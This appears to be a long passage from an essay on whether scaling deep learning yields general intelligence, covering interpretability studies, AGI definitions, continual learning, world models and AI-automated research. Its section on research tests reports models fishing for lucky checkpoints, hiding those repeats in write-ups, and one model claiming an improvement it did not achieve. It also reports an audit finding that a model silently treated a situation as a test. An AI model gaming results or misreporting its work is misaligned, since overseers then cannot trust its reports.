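When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to reproduce the whole board, it often got squares wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged. It had recovered as much of the board as its original task required. This is compatible with the earlier experiments, which showed that such a network uses a representation of the board to choose moves. Those experiments did not show that the representation is accurate in every detail or available for other purposes.

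### Steps and plans in a language model

Language models are far harder to examine, partly because a single neuron often responds to several things that seem unrelated. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku by training a second model to imitate its neurons with 30 million "features". Each feature is active only occasionally and often corresponds to one recognisable concept. For a given prompt, the researchers traced which features strengthened which others, through to the answer. They then tested the resulting diagram by changing activity inside the original model.

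In one test, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the diagram, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and switched on features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". It had therefore used the state as an intermediate step, without writing it down. The diagram also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model was also using a learned association alongside the two-step reasoning.

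The model also planned rhymes several tokens ahead, although it was trained to predict one token at a time. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. Suppressing them there and adding a feature for "green" changed which final word was likely, but doing the same at other positions had no effect.

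These findings show that such mechanisms exist but don't establish how common they are. Lindsey's team found planned words in about half of the poems it examined, and its method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried. The published examples come from that quarter. Even the successful diagrams are incomplete, because they leave out how attention selects positions to draw on.

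### Arithmetic from many small rules

Nikankin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined how openly available language models with up to 70 billion weights answer short arithmetic questions immediately. They found that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general method. Each important neuron responds to a simple pattern in the numbers and makes answers that fit the pattern more likely. For example, one neuron near the end of a network responded when the result was between 4 and 6.

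A made-up example shows how such rules can combine. For 226 − 68, one neuron might boost answers from 150 to 180, another answers ending in 8, and a third answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two rules leave 158, 168 and 178, and the third leaves only 158, although no neuron has done the subtraction.

Only about 1.5 per cent of the neurons in each layer were needed to reproduce most of the models' correct answers, and the researchers could match roughly nine in ten of those neurons to a type of rule. Switching off the neurons whose rules applied to a question lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of other important neurons. The rules were therefore unlikely to be a by-product of some hidden general method.

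Claude 3.5 Haiku adds in a similar way. For 36 + 59, Lindsey's team found one path that estimated the sum and another that determined that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the 1, the method taught in school. The last-digit features also appeared in quite different texts, such as when the model was working out a journal's year of publication from its volume number. So these rules are narrower than a procedure for addition but much more general than a list of sums.

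### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a gravitational force proportional to both masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that could predict planets' positions had also learned Newton's law.

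They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens. Its predictions of the planets' positions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation. The researchers then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its answers. The formulas were nonsense and differed from one sample of solar systems to the next. In one sample, the best fit was

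force ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

where m₁ is one of the masses. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's formula every time.

That comparison is less fair than it looks. A planet's path around a much heavier sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass, but the force on it is proportional to that mass. The network could learn the mass only from the sun's slight wobble, and the recorded positions were probably too coarse to show it. Measured in Earth-Sun distances, they came in steps of about 0.014, while Jupiter moves our Sun by only about 0.005. But the lack of information about mass can't explain the whole failure. Along any one orbit the force changes only with distance, and three of the five formulas didn't include distance.

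The network may not have learned forces because it doesn't need them to extend an ellipse. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) looks to the network's inductive biases to explain why it didn't learn them from so much data. In 2023, Pablo Lemos and colleagues recovered the law of gravitation from orbital data with a network that had Newton's laws of motion built in. A trained network can therefore find the missing law, but this one did so only after its designers had supplied much of the physics.

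### Whether the findings conflict

Studies of addition support both sides. Nanda's network trained on a single task, with the same 3,800 or so sums repeated thousands of times and a strong penalty on large weights. Language models train on sums scattered through other text, and Nikankin's team required them to answer immediately. A model that can write out each column can use a general method that way, so it has less need for one inside a single run of the network.

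The two mechanisms also overlap. A neuron that responds to the last digit of a sum is adding modulo 10, as on a clock with ten positions. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found that some of the language models Nikankin's team had studied represent numbers on several such circles at once, and argued that the models add by rotation. "Bag of heuristics" may partly describe, neuron by neuron, the same calculation that "clock" describes as a whole.

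Whether an Othello move is legal depends on the board, so training a network to predict legal moves favors tracking the board, at least roughly. By contrast, an ellipse is enough to predict an orbit. This difference matters for the argument that predicting text well enough requires general intelligence, because the orbit network predicted orbits almost perfectly without the theory a physicist would have used. The argument holds only where no shortcut predicts equally well. Ordinary text allows fewer shortcuts than a single kind of orbit does, because it also contains explanations, calculations and arguments about why planets move as they do.

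None of these studies supports the view that deep learning can only memorise. They weaken the strong scaling claim a little, because models with 70 billion weights used heuristics for arithmetic, just as smaller ones did. They weaken the moderate claim less, because weight decay, written-out steps and a change in the training data are all ordinary additions.

### How much of a network anyone understands

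Results on small networks may not carry over to large ones. Finding the clock took a lot of manual work, and Nanda and colleagues warned that their measures apply only to that task. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed in 2023 that even for the same sums, small changes in a network's design can lead it to learn a different method.

Researchers disagree sharply about how much of large models they understand. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that most neurons are interpretable. Counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, he estimates that about 90 per cent of those in the 32-billion-weight model Qwen3-32B have one main job and that only 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he started had estimated that about 1.7 per cent of neurons were interpretable, though it used weaker tools and studied an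 older model.

Cammarata thinks that many neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things grew outwards from one idea. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself". He also trained versions of an image network across a 300-fold range of sizes, and found that a small version might have one neuron for cars where a large one had many for different kinds of car. If the same holds for language models, larger models add finer distinctions within a structure that researchers can follow. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a November paper by his colleagues (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), supports his view with tests of whether written descriptions can predict when neurons fire.

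Others were unconvinced. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's internal workings.

Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be roughly right, because we can know when a neuron fires without knowing how neurons produce an answer together. A million neurons form about 500 billion pairs. To explain even one narrow skill, arithmetic, Nikankin's team had to show that the labelled neurons jointly produced the right answers.

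Anthropic's interpretability team had long tried to explain networks fully by breaking them into understandable parts. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account had proved difficult. The team now prioritises safety research that should be useful within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that doesn't show in a model's written reasoning and tracing its causes. It also continues some basic research on how models think and generalise. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Smith and colleagues (2025) explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that full understanding is still worth pursuing, and points to progress in finding simpler circuits that reproduce a network's behaviour accurately.

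Translating internal activity into text has worked better. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description, with greater rewards for more accurate reconstructions. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions showed that the model sometimes took a situation to be a test without writing so. The training doesn't require descriptions to be true, and Lindsey doesn't consider such tools reliable enough yet to be the main defence against misbehaviour.

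These descriptions help less with the question of general intelligence, because they can show that a model has worked something out but not whether it used a procedure or thousands of small rules. The need for better tools is growing, because Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

Even a complete account of how a network works would describe it only as it is now. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) includes predicting which abilities further training will produce among the field's unsolved problems. Nikankin's team followed a language model through training and found that heuristics appeared early and remained the main source of correct arithmetic. But an accurate examination of the clock network after its first thousand passes would have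 found a stored list of answers, which the network had replaced with a rule by the fourteen-thousandth pass.

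## What intelligence consists of, and whether the missing parts can be supplied

Looking inside a network can show what it lacks now, but not what more training or a new design could add. Many critics of scaling go further and name a part of intelligence that they expect deep learning to go on lacking. If X is that part, their argument runs:

1. General intelligence requires X.
2. Deep learning systems lack X.
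3. They will still lack X after all the changes that the scaling claim allows.
4. So the scaling claim is false.

Critics usually focus on the second premise, but their argument needs all three. The third is easiest to defend against the strong claim, which allows only scaling. It is harder against the moderate claim, which allows ordinary additions, and hardest against the broad claim, which allows any future form of deep learning.

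Whether the first premise is true depends on what general intelligence is. In 1953 a surgeon removed part of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his severe epilepsy, and afterwards Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of facts or events. He later scored an above-average 112 on an IQ test, and he improved at tracing a shape in a mirror although he didn't remember practising. If general intelligence is the ability to solve problems, Molaison had it and lasting memory isn't required, but if it includes learning a new job, he had mostly lost it.

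### Definitions of intelligence

In 2007 Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their measure of an agent π is

Υ(π) = the sum, over all environments μ, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simple environments count for more.

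Suppose there are only three environments, with programs of 5, 10 and 20 bits. A specialist that scores 0.9 in the simplest and 0 in the others gets a total of 0.9/32, or 0.028. A generalist that scores 0.5 in the simplest and 1 in the others gets a total of 0.017. The full measure includes many more environments of each length, but their weights still add up to at most 1, so a finite number of them accounts for nearly the whole score.

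Under this measure, an agent needs memory, a world model or any other component only to the extent that it helps earn reward, so premise 1 has to be argued for each component. But no computer can calculate K, and the ranking depends on the programming language used to measure the lengths. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that any computable agent comes close to the maximum score for some choice of language.

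*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach and lists the parts of intelligence. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of ...". It takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of factor analysis, and gives each 10 per cent of the total score.

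| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, by some of the same researchers, describes GPT-5 as roughly halfway to AGI. That depends on letting strong abilities make up for missing ones. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to this and uses a family of averages instead:

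M_p = ((x₁^p + … + x₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls, weak abilities lower the result more. For two abilities at 100 and 25 per cent, the result is 62.5 per cent at p = 1, 50 per cent as p approaches 0, and 40 per cent at p = −1. On a slightly revised set of scores, GPT-5 gets about 24 per cent when the result is averaged over a range of p, compared with an ordinary average of 58 per cent.

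The choice of average affects how much the score rises when a missing part is supplied. If GPT-5's memory storage rose from 0 to 5 points, the ordinary total would go from 57 to 62, and the average with p close to 0 would go from zero to 57 per cent. Neither figure measures how hard the improvement would be or how much more work the system could do.

Both sets of scores predate the models of 2026. In March 2026 Google DeepMind published its own cognitive framework, and *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public competition to build tests for it, because few such tests exist.

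In a 2022 exchange about scaling, the psychologist Steven Pinker called the concept of general intelligence meaningless. He defines intelligence as the use of information to attain a goal in an environment. A basketball strategy that is intelligent for a team that wants to win is stupid for one that wants to lose, so he argues that there are as many intelligences as goals and environments. He expected "better and better gadgets", and asked why anyone would care whether the best automated driver was also a good babysitter.

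Pinker's definition is close to Legg and Hutter's, except that it doesn't sum performance across environments. His argument counts against a power that solves every problem, but the working definition requires only the range of tasks that people can do, and people do them all with one brain. His forecast of separate gadgets has also held up poorly, since the same language models now prove theorems, write software and draft letters. He is right that a system could be extremely useful without covering the whole range. If that happens, much of the argument over missing parts will matter less than it seems to now.

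### Continual learning

Lasting memory is the clearest zero in the table, and continual learning is the most popular candidate for X. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that if someone explains a topic to a language model and returns the next day, the model has no record of the explanation unless software around it has saved one. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to Molaison's amnesia.

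Developers can't simply leave training switched on, because new training tends to destroy old skills. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and a network with two weights is enough to show it:

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Task A is to output 2 when both inputs are 1. Starting from zero, gradient descent raises both weights, w₁ and w₂, to 1. Task B is to output 0 when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0. Training on B alone lowers w₁ to 0 and leaves w₂ at 1, so the network now outputs 1 on task A instead of 2.

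Yet w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 2 would solve both tasks, and the network learns those weights if it trains on a mixture of the two. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* likewise attributes forgetting in real networks mainly to training on tasks in sequence, since the same networks usually do well when they train on the tasks together.

This is why developers mix old data with new when they update a model. Another method, low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a typical adapter adds about 65,000 weights to the existing 16.8 million. *Teaching AI to learn*, from the news site Transformer, reports that both methods are in regular use and that there is some evidence larger language models forget more. If so, making models larger won't solve the problem by itself.

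Another approach, described in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, stores details of a task in an optimised prompt while the model's weights change slowly. On reasoning tasks, this needed as little as a third of the training examples required by reinforcement learning on the weights alone. The model also stayed closer to its original behaviour and learned the next task more easily.

### Whether a model can learn without changing its weights

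Byrnes's argument that imitation can't teach continual learning began with a frozen network trying to copy one whose weights keep changing. In the discussion below *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, he made it more concrete. Train a language model on text that contains no linear algebra (the mathematics of matrices), nor anything that depends on it. Then put several linear algebra textbooks in its prompt and ask hard questions that the books don't answer. He predicts that it would fail, however long its chain of thought:

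1. The concepts build on one another. Nobody can understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrix multiplication.
2. Within one run of the network, information passes only from earlier layers to later ones, so the number of layers limits how many new concepts the model can build in sequence.
3. The next token requires a new run with the same weights, to which the textbooks are as unintelligible as before.
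4. The model's own notes are just more text in the prompt, so they don't help either.

A person who studied the same books for a few months would change as she read, and could then understand her notes.

One commenter rejected the last step, arguing that written tokens carry results from the last layer back to the first, so a model could work out what a matrix is and write an explanation suited to its own early layers. Later runs could quickly absorb that explanation and build on it. Reinforcement learning could reward explanations that prove useful. Byrnes replied that textbooks already contain the best explanations people have found.

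Some invented numbers show where they disagree. Suppose a subject has 40 concepts in sequence, each new concept takes four layers to build, and the network has 100 layers. One run can build 25 concepts. If a note can state the twenty-fifth concept in a form that a new run can take in using four layers, that run has 96 layers left, and the remaining 15 concepts need only 60. If every run must rebuild the first 25 concepts before it can use the note, rebuilding them takes all 100 layers and the model never gets past the twenty-fifth.

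We can't tell from theory which of these cases holds. A transformer that writes out enough steps can compute anything feasible, including a simulation of another network's training, as Byrnes acknowledges. But a simulation that wrote out every new weight would need at least a billion tokens to update a billion weights once. The answer depends on whether training produces a practical method.

Nobody seems to have run the linear algebra experiment. Byrnes pointed instead to the billions of dollars that companies spend each year on pretraining data, and to reports that models get lost in unusual private code. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is some evidence against his view, because a 17-million-line proof has to build on many intermediate results that weren't in any training data. Byrnes could answer that a new result expressed in familiar concepts is easier to use than a new concept, and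 that mathematicians had found models poor at inventing new concepts.

Another commenter proposed feeding the last layer's activity from the previous token into the first layer. That would remove the limit in step 2, but training would lose much of the parallelism that makes transformers efficient to scale. Byrnes's argument therefore weakens the strong claim more than it weakens the others. Even against the strong claim, its force depends on how deep the new learning has to be, and most jobs don't require mastering an unknown branch of mathematics.

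### Notes and other memory tools

For ordinary jobs, saved notes may be enough. Suppose an agent reads and writes 50,000 tokens a day and can take in a million at once. It would run out of room after 20 days. To retain what it needs from a working year of 250 days, it would have to condense 12.5 million tokens to under a million without losing the parts that would matter later.

*Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes to train that skill directly. One copy of a model would work on a task and write notes for a second copy, then earn a reward based on how well the second copy does. Some of the second copy's tasks would be unrelated to the first task, so that models also learn when to ignore their notes, and long notes would lower the reward. The paper reports no experiment, and the training could make the notes too dense for people to read.

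Epoch AI has measured something close to this with the board game *Earthborne Rangers*. *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* (Ou, late 2026) reported that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten plays, gaining nearly as much from practice as people did. Released models normally have frozen weights, so such gains have to come from what a model carries from one play to the next.

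The result weakens premise 2, though ten plays of a game are much less experience than a year in a job. It doesn't answer Byrnes's argument, because the game requires no long sequence of new concepts. Premise 3 is even weaker against the moderate claim, because notes, adapters and regular retraining on mixed data are all ordinary additions. But nobody has demonstrated a system that uses them to improve steadily at an open-ended job for months.

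### Learning from few examples

Continual learning alone wouldn't make models learn as quickly as people do, because a system could update its weights every night and still learn very slowly.

| Skill | Human practice | AI practice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Under 100 million words by age 13 | About 25 trillion words (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | 250,000 |
| Professional-level StarCraft II | At most 23 years of play | 60,000 years of play (AlphaStar) | 2,600 |
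| Driving | 50 hours, or 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour | 200 million miles (Waymo) | 130,000 |

The StarCraft figures come from *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a November 2025 essay that generously assumes a professional has played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35. DeepMind's AlphaStar also copied human games before its 60,000 years of practice against itself. The driving figures come from Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, and the 50 hours is what Florida requires of a learner driver.

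These comparisons are not quite fair. A learner driver has already spent about 16 years seeing and moving, with a brain that evolution prepared for both. Waymo's total includes years of service after its cars could already drive. DeepSeek's model also learned law, medicine and programming from its text, in many languages, though a child can see what people are talking about. Correcting for these differences would still not close the gap.

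The essay argues that scale can't make up for slow learning. Some skills leave almost no data, such as psychotherapy, where privacy prevents recording, or operating an obscure factory machine. Others change too quickly. StarCraft players who faced AlphaStar repeatedly apparently learned to beat it, while AlphaStar stayed the same. If a person needs ten demonstrations of a new procedure, a learner that is 100 times slower needs 1,000, and no employer will provide that many.

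But the ratios in the table describe learning nearly from nothing. An employer would see how much a trained model needs to learn one more task, and there the gap with humans is far smaller. GPT-3 could learn some tasks from a few examples in its prompt. GPT-6 Astra finished most levels of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than the human baseline, and the board-game results also suggest a smaller gap. Pretraining can use data very inefficiently and still produce a model that learns quickly, provided the new task resembles something in the training data.

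The essay denies that this condition is met. In late 2025 its author could find no case of a language model producing a correct new idea in any academic field, and took this as proof that models barely generalise. Mathematical results from 2026 have refuted that claim. The essay's argument about scarce data still stands, because mathematicians, unlike therapists, publish their work.

Chollet's definition of intelligence includes efficient learning, so it makes premise 1 true automatically. Under the working definition, a slow learner qualifies if it eventually learns, so efficiency is required only where data are scarce or conditions change, though such situations make up a large part of most jobs. The need for efficiency is a fair argument against the version of the strong claim in which developers collect training data for every skill, but a much weaker one against models that learn quickly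 after pretraining.

### Models of the physical world

Yann LeCun, who left Meta in late 2025 and started AMI Labs, thinks that language models lack a world model, an internal model of how things behave that an agent can use to predict the results of its actions. He objects to the training method as well as the data. A system that predicts every pixel of a video must use capacity on details that nobody could predict, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree.

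His alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts a summary instead. An encoder E turns what the system sees now, x, and what it sees next, y, into lists of numbers. A predictor P estimates the second list from the first and the action a:

error = |P(E(x), a) − E(y)|²

The encoder can leave out the leaves, but it could also leave out everything. An encoder that gave the same list for every input would have zero error, so the designers have to add something to prevent this. To plan, the system tries sequences of actions inside the model and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal.

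Meta's V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of video, and then from about 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. After that, it could move objects it hadn't seen before. The second stage is another example of quick learning after slow pretraining.

It is unclear whether general intelligence requires this kind of model. The working definition leaves out physical work, but engineers and nurses reason about physical things all the time. LeCun's supporters also think that understanding cause and effect would help with office work, such as breaking a product launch into steps.

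Evidence that language models lack world models is mixed. They easily handled LeCun's own test case, the object on a table that someone pushes, and the Othello network kept track of a board it had never seen. But in 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi routes through New York. The models gave valid directions almost every time, but the map implied by their answers contained streets that couldn't exist. When the researchers closed 1 per cent of the streets, forcing detours, one model's success rate fell from nearly 100 per cent to 67 per cent.

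Systems trained on video have similar faults. Transformer reports that Google's Genie 3 generates realistic scenes, but an agent can explore them for only a few minutes and can do little in them. World Labs, a start-up in the same field, complains that such systems show "what a viewer would see, not what is". Another start-up's chief executive compares current world models to GPT-2 and expects them to need far more data. Companies are already paying people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry.

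That makes the third premise hard to defend. JEPA is a trained neural network, so its success would confirm the broad claim. Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft are building world models too, and could connect one to a language model if text proved insufficient. The moderate claim would be in doubt only if language models had to be replaced rather than extended.

Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist, thinks deep learning isn't enough on its own. He compares a language model to a net, which has holes however densely it is woven, and wants to combine it with a symbolic system whose concepts can change after training. His company, Unreasonable Labs, says its platform designed a strong, light and flexible sheet based on the scales of a butterfly's wing. But when Transformer's writer and editor gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem, it produced something similar. Scientists had also published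 on such structures for decades, so the example doesn't show that language models lack anything.

### Letting AI find the missing part

Suppose that one of these parts really is missing. A supporter of scaling can answer that the models need not contain it if they can do the research that finds it. This reply has premises too:

1. AI systems without X can do a large share of AI research, or make human researchers much faster.
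2. Research of the kind they are good at can discover X.
3. Limits on compute for experiments don't stop the work.
4. The system that results is still deep learning.

The first premise is false if research requires X. The essay on learning speed makes this objection, describing research as one of the most changeable jobs. A commenter on Byrnes's essay replied that AI research still has many easy improvements to find that need no new branch of mathematics, so models could find them with the concepts they already have.

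Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 per cent of its research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings. The estimate depends heavily on what "led" means. In June, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Anthropic had said that people made only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions. Both figures can be right if people still choose most projects and Claude makes the many small choices within them.

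A company's figures about itself may be unreliable. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's own research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is better evidence, since METR's staff had unusual access to the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the main results. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast). AI assistance probably caused most of the increase, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent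 further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning, and METR thought much of the evidence was open to several interpretations.

### Research without a quick check

Tests of complete research projects look worse. In Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a training technique. They had no internet access. Epoch compared the results with a technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes:

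share of the gain = (agent's score − baseline) / (human method's score − baseline)

After a correction for the extra time its method took, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement over the baseline. If the baseline were 50 and the human method scored 60, this would be a score of 51.5. GPT-5.6 Sol's method also seems to be copied from earlier ones. Claude Fable 5's technique brought no improvement, although the model claimed one.

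Both models also repeated nearly identical runs and kept the best, which one described as a way "to fish for better checkpoints". If scores vary by luck with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, even if the method has no effect. Sol's write-up left out the repeats, and Fable's barely mentioned them.

Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training did better but still fell short of its result. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published technique. Claude Fable 5.1 tried the same and gave up after several bad results. So the models had trouble carrying out an idea as well as coming up with one.

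Epoch's comparison holds the agents to a rather high standard, because the human technique was a published success. Many researchers try ideas that never get that far, so a typical researcher with 3,000 hours of chip time might also fail. The comparison also covers only one technique, but other tests have had similar results. Prime Intellect, a company that trains open models, had agents try to improve a training procedure without internet access. The stronger models chose better experiments and interpreted noisy results more sensibly, but no run produced a fundamentally new method.

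Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions that human researchers had already worked on but not published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers judged the resulting papers and rejected both. The study belongs to CRUX, a Princeton evaluation project, and MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) notes that CRUX members recorded their predictions before the runs. Two papers are a tiny sample, and the judges already had their own answers to the questions. However, their work on the same questions also made them the people best able to recognize a shallow paper.

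METR's capability update of November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, found that the length of task that models can complete was still growing exponentially, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

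Internal company figures also suggest that benchmarks overstate what models can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an extrapolation of METR's trend with what OpenAI and Google report about their own use of AI. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, the extrapolated length was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Some gap is expected because real projects are messier than test tasks, but one this large makes it unsafe to assume that an agent can take over research projects as long as its benchmark horizon.

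These findings don't contradict METR's estimate of a doubled pace. A model that writes code and runs experiments can speed up people who supply the ideas. How far this can go depends on the rest of the work. If programming takes half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project takes

0.5 + 0.5/10 = 0.55

of the original time, which is a speed-up of 1.8. Even instantaneous programming would only double the speed. A twofold acceleration is therefore what we would expect if AI were close to taking over half the work and could do none of the other half, though it is also what we would expect partway through a much larger rise.

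In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) describes a feedback loop in which more capable models supply more research labour, this labour adds to total research effort, and that effort produces more capable models. He thinks the recent evidence strongly supports the first link. On the second, he thinks it rules out the view that a shortage of compute for experiments already cancels the benefit of extra labour, but such a shortage could still appear later. Some improvements may also work only at very large scale, where each experiment is expensive. He changed his view of the third link only slightly, and considers it an open question whether progress would keep accelerating once AI did all the research.

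### Which scaling claim this supports

The reply doesn't support the strong claim, because its premise is that larger versions of today's models would lack something. It supports the moderate claim if the missing part is an ordinary addition, such as a better way to train models to keep notes. If the discovery is a different kind of network, it supports only the broad claim. All three claims would be false if AI researchers found a symbolic system and replaced neural networks with it, even though deep learning had led to the discovery.

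The moderate claim allows additions of the size the field makes every year or two. But if AI doubles the speed of research, a year's additions become twice as large, and almost any discovery would eventually count as ordinary. The claim is definite only if we limit additions to the size of past ones, such as chain of thought.

AI research is most likely to supply the missing parts that can be tested quickly. Continual learning is one, since an agent can check whether a model does better on the tenth attempt than on the first and still retains its old skills. Learning from few examples is nearly as easy to test. The ability to choose a good research question is much harder to test, because the result may take years to judge. It is also the ability that the agents in these studies most clearly lacked.

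## What the history of AI methods and expert opinion can support

Nobody can test in advance whether research will supply the missing parts of general intelligence, so people often turn to the record of earlier methods and predictions. They infer what will happen to deep learning from what happened in past cases. This requires no theory of how neural networks work, but the conclusions depend heavily on which cases they include.

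### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) used four cases to argue that general methods which use more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge, because computation keeps getting cheaper.

| Field | Methods based on human knowledge | What won |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Programs built on how people understand the game | Deep search, which beat the world champion in 1997 |
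| Go | Programs that used knowledge of the game to avoid search | Search combined with learning from self-play, 20 years later |
| Speech recognition | Rules about words, sounds and the vocal tract | Statistical models, and later deep learning |
| Vision | Searching images for edges and simple solid shapes | Convolutional networks |

In each field, built-in knowledge helped at first and then progress levelled off.

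Sutton picked these cases himself, and he didn't count methods that used a lot of computation and failed. The cases also compare rival methods, so they suggest which kind will be ahead in ten years, but the best method can still fall short of general intelligence. The winners also kept changing. In speech recognition, statistical models beat hand-written rules and then lost to deep learning. That record fits the moderate and broad scaling claims better than the strong one.

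Critics object that some of the best systems are hybrids of neural networks and symbolic methods. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* gives the example of Stockfish, the leading chess program, which combines a neural network with a tree of allowable moves. But searching a tree is one of the two methods Sutton recommends, so Stockfish is stronger evidence against relying on networks alone than against his view. In another example, a robot-vision system needed 700,000 training examples to reach 99 per cent accuracy with a network alone, but a tenth as many once its designer added symbolic reasoning. Sutton expects such gains in the short term but claims that they run out.

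It isn't clear that Sutton's argument favors language models. He wanted agents that "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", and in a 2025 interview he doubted that language models qualify, because they learn from what people have written.

### The successful first step

The opposing argument is that earlier AI methods also looked promising and then stalled, so deep learning may too. It is called the pessimistic induction, after an argument in the philosophy of science that many successful theories of the past turned out to be false. In 1965 Herbert Simon, whose programs proved theorems by manipulating symbols, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) blames over-promising for several "winters" in the field.

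Skalse's version of the historical argument, in *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling*, is mainly about predictions. For example, people expected vision to be easier than planning, but it turned out to be harder. He rightly presents this as a reason to be less certain in both directions.

He also describes a "fallacy of the successful first step", in which a technique solves an easy form of a problem but nobody can extend it to the full problem. His examples vary in quality.

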